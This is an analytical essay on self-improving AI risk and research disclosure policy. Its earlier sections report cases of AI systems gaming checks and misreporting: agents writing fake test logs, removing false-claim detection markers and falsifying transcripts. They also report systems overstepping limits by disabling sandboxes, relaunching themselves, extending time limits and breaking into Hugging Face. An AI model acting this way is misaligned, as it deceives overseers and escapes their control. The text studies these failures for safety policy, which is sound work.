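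An OpenAI experiment from 2019 gives a simpler example of training making a mistake worse. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. The training objective was roughly

reward − *β* × (distance from ordinary text)

where the reward predicts human ratings and *β* sets how strongly the objective penalises strange text. A coding change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people liked least. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to halt training, since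 the raters were the people who could see what was going wrong.

Developers of self-improving programs ran into related problems much earlier. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, developed EURISKO in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It searched for useful ideas using rules of thumb, and it could write new rules and score their value. One new rule quickly earned almost the highest possible score. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard he added, so he put a small part of the code where they could not alter it. Another rule recommended deleting every rule the program had written, and by luck that rule was among the first EURISKO deleted.

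In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues described the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program that used a language model to improve other programs and to rewrite itself, without changing the model. They tested how often the code the model wrote would switch off a sandbox. With GPT-4, this happened in about 0.4% of attempts, and adding a warning to the instructions did not reliably help. At that rate, the chance of at least one such case in 1,000 independent attempts is about 98%. A self-improvement loop could easily make far more attempts than that, so a fault that seems rare in testing could be almost certain to appear in use.

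The AI Scientist, released in 2024 by the Japanese company Sakana AI, planned and ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. Its developers ran it with little sandboxing. In one run it changed its code so that the program kept launching copies of itself until someone stopped it by hand. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making them faster. The developers reported all this and recommended strict sandboxing.

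The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI and academic researchers presented in 2025, was closer to the kind of system an access policy would cover. It was a coding agent that rewrote its own code and kept an archive of versions to build on. Over many rounds, its score on a standard test of software repair rose from 20% to 50%. But some versions falsely claimed to have run tests and wrote fake logs of the results. When the researchers tried to have the system correct this fault, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect false claims, although its instructions said not to. The researchers caught this because they had kept a record of the changes.

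These prototypes did little harm, and their builders could find the faults by reading the code. That was no longer practical at the scale of the July attack. METR also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. All the cases it saw were small, but they mean that a developer can't assume its logs are accurate.

### What the record implies about f_E

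The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that expertise does not reliably keep AI agents contained. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Suppose a developer has *k* serious incidents while building self-improving AI, and each independently has a chance *q* of turning into a catastrophe before anyone can stop it. Then

f_E = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

The number of incidents may be large. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 cases public. Losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that an attack succeeded. With 80 incidents (*k* = 80), f_E would be 5% if about one incident in 1,560 turned catastrophic, and 20% if about one in 360 did.

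Eighty incidents without a catastrophe cannot show which of these is closer. A developer would get through all 80 safely 95% of the time if f_E were 5%, and 80% of the time if it were 20%. Even if each incident had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, which would put f_E at about 55%, the developer would have a 45% chance of getting through all 80 safely. The chance that four experts would all avoid catastrophe is 81% at a 5% failure rate, as in the earlier example, and about 41% at 20%, so a clean record for all four would favour the lower rate by only about two to one.

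That is also generous to the experts, because none of the incidents happened in a closed loop, where *q* could be higher. A faulty system might influence its successor's training, or work so quickly that an 11-day delay would matter far more than it did in July. But *q* could also fall as developers improve monitoring and containment. We can't tell from the 2026 record which effect would be larger.

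Public incident counts are a poor way to compare developers, because a company that looks for failures and reports them will seem worse than one that does neither. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic described, and was surprised that it disclosed them. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesman made a related complaint about the state's lawsuit, saying that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem.

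Selective disclosure can also make a developer look safer than it is. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says its investigation has been extensive and transparent. On 16 September it published six reports on its models and a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a developer intends. Even if California's figures are right, OpenAI may have had good reasons for leaving some incidents out, for example because they were trivial, but outsiders can't check that without seeing those incidents.

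It counts strongly in the experts' favor that these developers noticed their failures, disclosed them and paused. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run, moved staff to safety and security work, and gave up a planned release. Anthropic suspended some of its own training. By California's account, OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes, compared with 11 days in July. A developer that can recover from its mistakes has a lower f_E than one would estimate from its number of incidents alone.

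But recovery depends on someone noticing in time. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's staff had let the earlier test continue after tracing the agents' activity. In September, quick detection did not lead to a quick stop. OpenAI's improvements therefore support a lower estimate of f_E than its conduct in July would, but not a negligible one. The record is compatible with both 5% and 20%, and in the earlier example, restricting outsiders' access removes only half as much risk at 20% as at 5%.

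Better evidence would have to include incidents that developers don't choose to publish. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigators to examine which training runs produced a fault and whether the developer's fix addresses its cause, which could take weeks or months for a single incident. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo Research will test whether existing safeguards would catch a model covertly working against its developer. If the assessors can publish how many failures they find and how many of those the company had missed, outsiders will have a much better basis for estimating f_E.

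## Whether less experienced developers are more dangerous

The earlier example assumed that a capable attempt by an outsider has a 20% chance (f_L) of ending in catastrophe. Nobody appears to have measured f_L directly, but the case for excluding outsiders in particular depends on it being higher than the chance for experts.

### Building a system and controlling it

Making an AI system improve itself takes different skills from keeping it under control. To build the system, a team needs working training code, enough hardware, and ideas that produce a better model each round. To control it, the team has to notice when the system has learned something nobody wanted, contain it, and stop it in time. The case for restriction depends on there being developers who could build such a system if they had the methods, but couldn't control it.

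In the formula for overall risk, the ability to build a system affects *a*, the chance that an outsider makes a capable attempt, and the ability to control the system affects f_L. In the example, a capable attempt by an outsider is four times as dangerous as one by an expert (20% against 5%). But the typical outsider is less dangerous than the typical expert (2% against 5%), because most outsiders never get a system working.

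Skill can therefore make a developer more dangerous before it makes it safer. As a crude model, suppose that a developer of skill *s*, between 0 and 1, can build a self-improving system with probability *s* and then loses control of it with probability 1 − *s*. Its chance of causing a catastrophe is

*s* × (1 − *s*)

which is 9% for a novice at 0.1, 25% for a middling team at 0.5, and 9% again for an expert at 0.9. Real skills needn't rise together like this, but the model shows why "less experienced" is too broad a category. Complete beginners may be fairly harmless, and the worrying developers are the ones who are almost good enough.

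Most reassuring arguments about outsiders concern beginners. A weak team's run will usually crash, or its model will stop improving, and nobody else will be harmed. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that prominent researchers such as OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy had tried for years to get models to train and improve other models, with only minor gains. Karpathy is far more skilled than most people who might try. Outsiders also tend to have less computing power, so even a system that escaped their control would probably be smaller and slower, giving others more time to respond.

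But outsiders may be failing harmlessly partly because they lack the experts' methods. If so, their failures are a poor guide to what would happen if they had the methods, and may even be a sign that restriction is working. If they fail mainly because they lack hardware, the methods wouldn't help them much and restriction would add little. Inexperience also doesn't always stop people from designing something dangerous. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, young physicists with no weapons background designed a credible atomic bomb from public sources.

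### Safety practice outside the leading companies

The main reason to expect a high f_L is that outsiders have fewer safety staff, weaker security, less outside testing and less practice at noticing faults. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the broadest comparison of such practices, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported.

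The differences are large on some points that matter for self-improving AI. For risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute gave three companies a C+ and the other six a D+ or lower, including four failing grades. It urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework, which commits a company to testing for particular dangers and responding to what it finds. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no data on AI research and development in xAI's evaluations. A company that doesn't test whether its models can do AI research might not notice that it had started a self-improvement loop. Announcing the previous edition of the Institute's assessment, Cumming (2025) wrote in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the top performers were widening the gap between themselves and the other companies.

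These grades are only indirect evidence about f_L. The index covers nine substantial developers and none of the start-ups and small groups that a restriction would mostly affect. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs. OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment, but the evidence for that ranking ended about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

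No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, the part of the index closest to loss of control, and six of the nine failed. The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. The Los Angeles Times reports that the companies acknowledge having no clear way to keep ever more capable models under control. If nobody yet knows how to control a self-improving system, outsiders can't be much worse at it than the experts. The experts may be better mostly at noticing trouble and stopping early.

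Frontier developers don't always have that advantage either, since Hugging Face, which is not one, noticed the July break-in first. It analysed the attack with an open-weight model from Z.ai because the guardrails on American models interfered, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

### A start-up that aims at self-improvement

Recursive Superintelligence is closer to the kind of developer that an access policy would have to classify. It calls recursive self-improvement the "fastest path to superintelligence", and it launched with $650 million, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, was previously chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, according to a Thought Economics interview with him, but the company lacks a record of training frontier models and keeping them contained.

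One of its co-founders, Jeff Clune, defends his decision to build such systems in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He argues that the benefits outweigh the risks and that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should be among those who do. He points to earlier work he did with colleagues on programs that automatically search AI models for surprising abilities and failures. That work is relevant to control, and many larger companies have founders who are less interested in control.

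Clune is much less specific about what the company will do. He promises that it will prioritise safety and increase its efforts as the technology becomes more powerful, but he names no safety framework, no level of capability at which the company would stop, and no outside tester. Few readers would expect these details in a personal essay, so their absence doesn't show that the company has no plans. But it leaves a regulator, or a rival deciding whether to share a method, with very little to check. Even sincere good intentions don't protect against the unilateralist's curse.

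### Building on models that others have trained

Few outsiders would train a model from scratch. Most would start from one that another company has already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and some of that good behaviour might carry over. How much carries over depends on the model. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Among other measures, the tracker reports the share of runs in which AI agents cheated at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models.

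UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the two companies took the top seven places. The table compares some of the tracker's results with the July grades.

| Developer | Overall safety grade | How often its models cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
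| xAI | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The results for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic fit the view that better safety practice produces better-behaved models, but Google DeepMind's do not. One of its models cheated about eight times as often as another, so a company's general expertise is a poor guide to how any particular model will behave. GPT-6.2 Astra can evade some kinds of monitoring, which is also a reason for caution about its 0.8% result. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also does private testing for AI companies.

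An outsider who wants to retrain a model would normally have to use an open-weight one. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most often. Open models were also generally easier to hijack with instructions hidden in the text they read. Attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told reporters that anyone hosting an open-weight model would want to know it has "reasonable alignment built in". These results suggest that many outsiders would start with a model that has little of it.

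Further training can also undo good behaviour, and a self-improvement loop that changes the model consists largely of further training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated an Anthropic experiment with open models and openly available tools, the kind an outsider would have. The models consistently learned to cheat during training, and in some tests, but not all, this led to other egregious misbehaviour. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* found that models trained on minor cheating also became more willing to cheat when it meant doing serious harm and evading oversight. The post treats this as limited evidence because the models may have realised they were being tested.

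Experts face this problem too, as OpenAI did before the July attack. But outsiders would have fewer people looking for the fault and would more often start from a model that already cheats. They can avoid some of this by improving only the software around the model, as the Self-Taught Optimizer did.

### Whether access makes up for expertise

An inexperienced team with a good AI assistant might not need much expertise of its own. Two experiments have tested versions of this idea, one with AI agents working alone and one with human beginners.

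Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions from two machine-learning papers. The papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, and access to graphics processors and the open web. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

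They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could handle the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When their own reviewing program rejected draft after draft, they added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half their credits unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way, except that this agent ran out of credits in just over two days.

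Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic limits what the model will do in AI research. But the result is compatible with METR's later finding that AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, where skilled people choose the problems and judge the results.

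For an access policy, the gap between the agents' engineering and their judgement matters more than the rejections. Such an agent might be of little help to an outsider who had to discover a method for self-improvement, but one who already had the method in enough detail would mostly need engineering, which the agents could do. So the experiment gives some support to withholding methods, but it also suggests that a leaked method would be easier to use than it once was.

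The test with human beginners comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with internet access alone or with AI models as well. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed all the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

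The trial had only nine completions in all, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI help also got further, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. It seems more likely that AI help gave a modest benefit than that it gave none.

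The trial probably understates what an assistant could do for an inexperienced AI developer. It used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, though they ran without the filters that normally block help with dangerous biology. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Nearly all AI development happens on a computer, where an agent can do the work itself instead of explaining it to a beginner.

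### Skill to build before skill to control

Capable assistants could remove the protection that comes from outsiders' lack of skill. If they doubled the chance that an outsider makes a capable attempt, from 10% to 20%, and changed nothing else, the overall risk in the example would rise from 46% to 64%. To keep it at 46%, they would also have to halve f_L. Assistants might become useful for building self-improving AI before they become useful for controlling it, which would increase the risk.

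One decent reason to expect that order is that AI models improve fastest at tasks a program can score, and much of the work of building AI is like that, since a test can show whether a change improves the next model. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, including speeding up the training of a small language model, but say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is of this kind. Developers can also buy some of this work ready-made. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that sells AI companies practice tasks with scoring included, and argues that agents are now speeding up every part of that industry's work.

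Control is harder to score, because a system with no faults and a system with hidden faults can get the same result, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's undeserved perfect score showed. Somebody has to suspect that a good result is wrong, which takes judgement that the agents in the research experiment lacked. Their reviewing program raised many of the objections that the human experts thought most damning, but it listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A beginner whose assistant reported a dangerous fault in the same way might well carry on. Experienced developers can make this kind of mistake too, as OpenAI's staff did when they misjudged a warning in June.

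Assistants may also be good at control. In the research experiment, the agent in charge caught all five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the agents. However, experienced researchers had told the agent in charge to check. In one run, an agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's files. Someone used to running agents would know to look for that.

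Computing power limits what less experienced developers can do. Tadepalli's model implies that hardware explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, and sceptics cited in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* think so too. If so, an assistant without that hardware would help an outsider much less than it helps Anthropic.

### What would show that outsiders fail more often

The safety grades and cheating rates make it more likely than not that f_L is higher than f_E. They don't show how much higher, and the example's ratio of four to one could be much too high or much too low. Public incident counts are a poor way to compare even the experts with each other, so they can't establish the size of the difference either.

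A better test would give expert and inexperienced teams the same model, hardware and methods inside a secure environment, with a fault deliberately hidden in the training process, such as a reward for a subtle form of cheating. Researchers would record how often each team missed the fault and how long it took to stop the run. If experts missed 5% of the faults and outsiders missed 20%, about 75 independent trials per group would give an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual level of statistical significance. There aren't 75 expert companies, so the expert trials would have to use separate teams within the leading ones. A missed fault need not lead to a catastrophe, but teams that miss more faults or take longer to stop the run make one more likely.

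Incident records could help compare experts with outsiders if every developer used similar monitoring and independent investigators saw all the alerts. A higher rate of serious incidents per training run among outsiders would then be evidence of a higher f_L, provided the runs were of similar size. Similar rates in both groups would weaken the case for treating experts differently.

It would also be worth giving some of the inexperienced teams the experts' monitoring tools and containment software. If that closed most of the gap, sharing those tools would lower f_L without anyone having to keep the methods secret. If the gap remained, it would more likely come from judgement and experience, which are much harder to share.

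## Withholding research results

The simplest way to keep a method from less experienced developers is not to publish it. Suppose a company discovers a way of organising AI agents that makes them much better at finding improvements to training. It could publish the technique, perhaps with working code. It could announce only that its agents now find improvements faster. Or it could say nothing, in which case others would learn the technique only if it leaked or they discovered it themselves.

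A developer can often keep its methods secret, but it usually can't hide for long that it got a result. If its next model is much better than expected, rivals will guess that something worked. Staying silent is also hard for a company with customers and investors. Anthropic, for example, announced its own acceleration in a share prospectus.

### What others learn from a bare announcement

Knowing that something works is useful even without knowing how. Suppose there are 20 plausible ways to organise the agents, and researchers think there is a 10% chance that one of them works and a 90% chance that none does. Each costs $1 million to try, and a working one is worth $50 million. The first attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, so it returns $250,000 on average and isn't worth making. If a rival announces that one of the 20 works, the chance rises to 5% and the average return to $2.5 million.

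The announcement also keeps people from giving up. After ten failures, a team that hadn't heard of the rival's success would think it only about 5% likely that one of the remaining ten works. A team that had heard would know the answer was among those ten, so its next attempt would have a 10% chance of working.

In the earlier example, *a*, an outsider's chance of making a capable attempt, fell to 3% only if outsiders waited an average of about 2.8 years for the methods. If news of a success halved that wait, *a* would fall only to about 5% in the first year, and the overall risk would be about 34% instead of 28%.

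Announcing a result without the technique behind it is most useful to rivals with enough hardware and researchers to make repeated attempts at reproducing it. Many outsiders lack those resources. A small group gains much more from the technique itself, and most of all from working code. Withholding the technique while revealing the result therefore holds back small groups more than it holds back other frontier developers.

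### When publishing helps misuse more than protection

Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom calls it a data hazard when the danger lies in the details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous even without the details. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb was dangerous before anyone knew how to build one.

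Bostrom also describes attention hazards, where somebody draws attention to information that is already available. These matter for self-improving AI because researchers have published well over a thousand papers on it since 2024, and an outsider may struggle to tell which ones to take seriously. If a frontier company said that one of those published techniques was behind its recent gains, others would no longer have to search for it, even though the company had revealed no new technique.

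In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that the effect of openness depends on what a developer shares. He thought sharing safety measures and goals was probably good, but that sharing science, source code and possibly capability information could narrow the gap between competitors around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer that paused for a safety check might then lose its lead, which would give developers more reason to skip the check. Bostrom expected greater openness to do mostly good in the short term, so his argument for secrecy gets stronger as self-improving AI gets closer.

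In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offered a more practical test, which asks whether publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than it helps people who would protect against misuse. They warned AI researchers against assuming that the answer from computer security, where publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, also applies to AI. The table applies their factors to a technique for self-improvement.

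| Question | A flaw in software | A technique for self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Would those who might misuse it have it anyway? | Often, since attackers look for flaws too | Wealthy rivals perhaps, small groups probably not soon |
| Could they use it? | Often with little equipment | Only with a good model and enough hardware |
| Would publication help defenders? | Yes, it tells the maker what to fix | Somewhat, though many safety researchers lack the hardware to test it |
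| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch | No known general way to keep such a system under control |
| Can the fix reach everyone who needs it? | Usually, through software updates | Only if every developer adopts it, including careless ones |

The most important difference between publishing a self-improvement technique and disclosing a software flaw is that there is no comparable patch for the technique. Once a software company has patched a flaw, knowing about it is much less useful to an attacker. Using the technique requires hardware, which offers some protection, but less as computing gets cheaper.

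Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is an imperfect fit because it deals with attackers and defenders, whereas a careless developer could use the same paper both to build a system and to control it. Publication might then raise *a* but lower f_L, the failure rate of outsiders' attempts. If it raised *a* from 3% to 5%, f_L would have to fall from 20% to below 12% for publication to reduce the risk from outsiders.

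A paper on how such systems fail could well pass that test, while a training recipe probably wouldn't. So a developer might publish the faults it found and the monitoring that caught them, but leave out the training technique. OpenAI did something like this when it explained that training had rewarded an agent for copying hidden software. But a developer can't always leave out the technique, since fully explaining a fault may require describing the training that produced it.

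The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was an early example of an organisation that made secrecy its default. In November 2018, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI worried that its work might help others build powerful AI sooner, and it wanted its researchers to be able to think without judging the danger of each idea. Three months later, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse.

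At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the research MIRI had been keeping private had largely failed. Outsiders can't tell whether the policy ever stopped anything dangerous from spreading, because they never saw most of the research it covered. But MIRI had no product to sell, so it was unlikely to be hiding its work for profit. That motive is harder to rule out for the companies that now hold most of the knowledge about self-improving AI, since they all have products to sell.

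### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November published its estimate that AI had doubled the pace. Anthropic was not obliged to give METR access. According to HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*, METR said the company shared more than the two had originally planned.

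According to Thezvi, the data METR could see included the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, its training compute in different areas, its spending on AI agents, and records attributing progress to particular staff members. Anthropic refused a few requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

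In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether a finding depended on the removed material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis behind METR's finding that no bottleneck was likely to stop progress soon.

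METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but said it could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing what they covered, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions, saying the information could give rivals a roadmap and was commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He called the decision a trade-off and, as ETV Bharat reports, said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

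The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that the public now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This would be a problem even if everyone trusted METR completely, because other experts might have interpreted the unpublished evidence differently. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

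It is hard to judge how much the missing pages would have helped a rival. METR described most of the redacted information as "very high-level", which suggests that it did not give detailed instructions. Even high-level information can be an idea hazard, meaning that the general idea alone is useful to others. If a company said that most of its gains came from letting agents redesign its training data, rivals would learn from that one sentence where to spend their computing power.

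A hint of that kind would mainly help companies with the hardware and staff to work out the details, such as OpenAI or Google, rather than a small start-up. The redactions are therefore a fairly weak example of keeping methods from less experienced developers, and probably did more to slow other experts. Slowing those experts could still reduce the risk if Bostrom is right that close competition discourages precautions, but only if the leader uses the extra time to take them.

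### Safety or commerce

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, doubts that Anthropic is using it that way. HeadTopics reports that he called it "pretty rich" for Anthropic to justify its redactions by citing the risk that others would go faster, when Anthropic itself did not appear to be slowing down much. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a strong reason to protect its lead.

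Anthropic's safety reason may have been sincere despite Kokotajlo's objection. The company might believe that it handles fast progress better than its rivals do, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the whole industry in September to slow down together. But Anthropic gave up little by withholding the evidence and protected its business, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from the decision about how much the company would give up for safety.

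Commercial and safety motives for withholding results usually lead to the same decision. If Anthropic published a record of which researchers produced which gains, rivals could use it to decide whom to hire. That would hurt Anthropic's business and speed up its rivals' work. An outsider who sees only that the record is missing can't tell which of these consequences the company wanted to avoid.

The motives are easier to tell apart when information reveals a danger but not a method. Anthropic's August risk report may be an example. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading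 indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The figure of two matters because Anthropic's own safety threshold refers to two years' worth of progress in one. The public statement matched the company's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But "close to two, and possibly above it" would have given readers much more information about the risk. It is hard to see what a rival could have built with that wording, so preventing others from going faster is a poor explanation for leaving it out.

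A company's motive for redacting a paper doesn't change how much that redaction slows rivals, but it helps predict what the company will do next. A company that withholds research mainly for profit may also hide news that would alarm investors or regulators, and it may publish a dangerous technique once publication helps it attract researchers or customers.

Someone who can read a report both with and without redactions is much better placed to check them. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic risk report and commented on the company's choices. But for the February 2026 report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. For the November assessment, METR said it could not judge whether the redactions were commercially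 justified.

The effect of redactions also varies a lot. METR's report on its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist, among other things. Lucas Sato, writing for METR on the forum LessWrong, said that these omissions had not affected the report's conclusions or tone. The redactions in the Anthropic report, by contrast, left readers without most of the best evidence.

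A reviewer with technical knowledge and no stake in the company could go through the redactions one by one and say which of the hidden passages would speed up other developers. Congress could also demand the full report, and thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. But everyone who receives the evidence becomes another possible source of a leak. METR's *Updates* (2026) discloses that attackers stole one of the organisation's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

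### Publishing the pace of progress

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that on 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures that frontier companies normally treat as trade secrets. The figures measure how well its models predict text after pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that companies will use such a measure to agree on limits to development.

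The measure is log-perplexity. A model reads text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If *p*_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at step *i*, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*_1 + ln *p*_2 + … + ln *p*_N)

A perfect predictor would score zero, but no model could reach that on real text because more than one continuation is usually possible. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula, a score of 0.99 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that a model scoring about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 tokens, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

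These scores show OpenAI's progress without revealing its data, model designs or training recipe. Other companies can also compare their models with OpenAI's without revealing these details about their own. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI's base model scored 0.819 on the same dataset, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

But log-perplexity misses much of the progress in AI models. Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI's models improved mostly through later training and learning to reason in steps, which Pachocki acknowledges the measure doesn't capture. Companies are also hard to compare because their models use different training data and divide text into tokens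 differently. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it.

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models. A rival learns from these figures roughly how useful the agents are, but not how to train them.

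Publishing the pace of progress still has some of the effects of a bare announcement. OpenAI's scores suggest that pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a rival that had moved its hardware to other kinds of training might move some back. Pachocki also wrote that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and that an avalanche of pretraining advances was conceivable as soon as 2027. His statement is an attention hazard because every well-funded competitor can learn from it where to look for advances.

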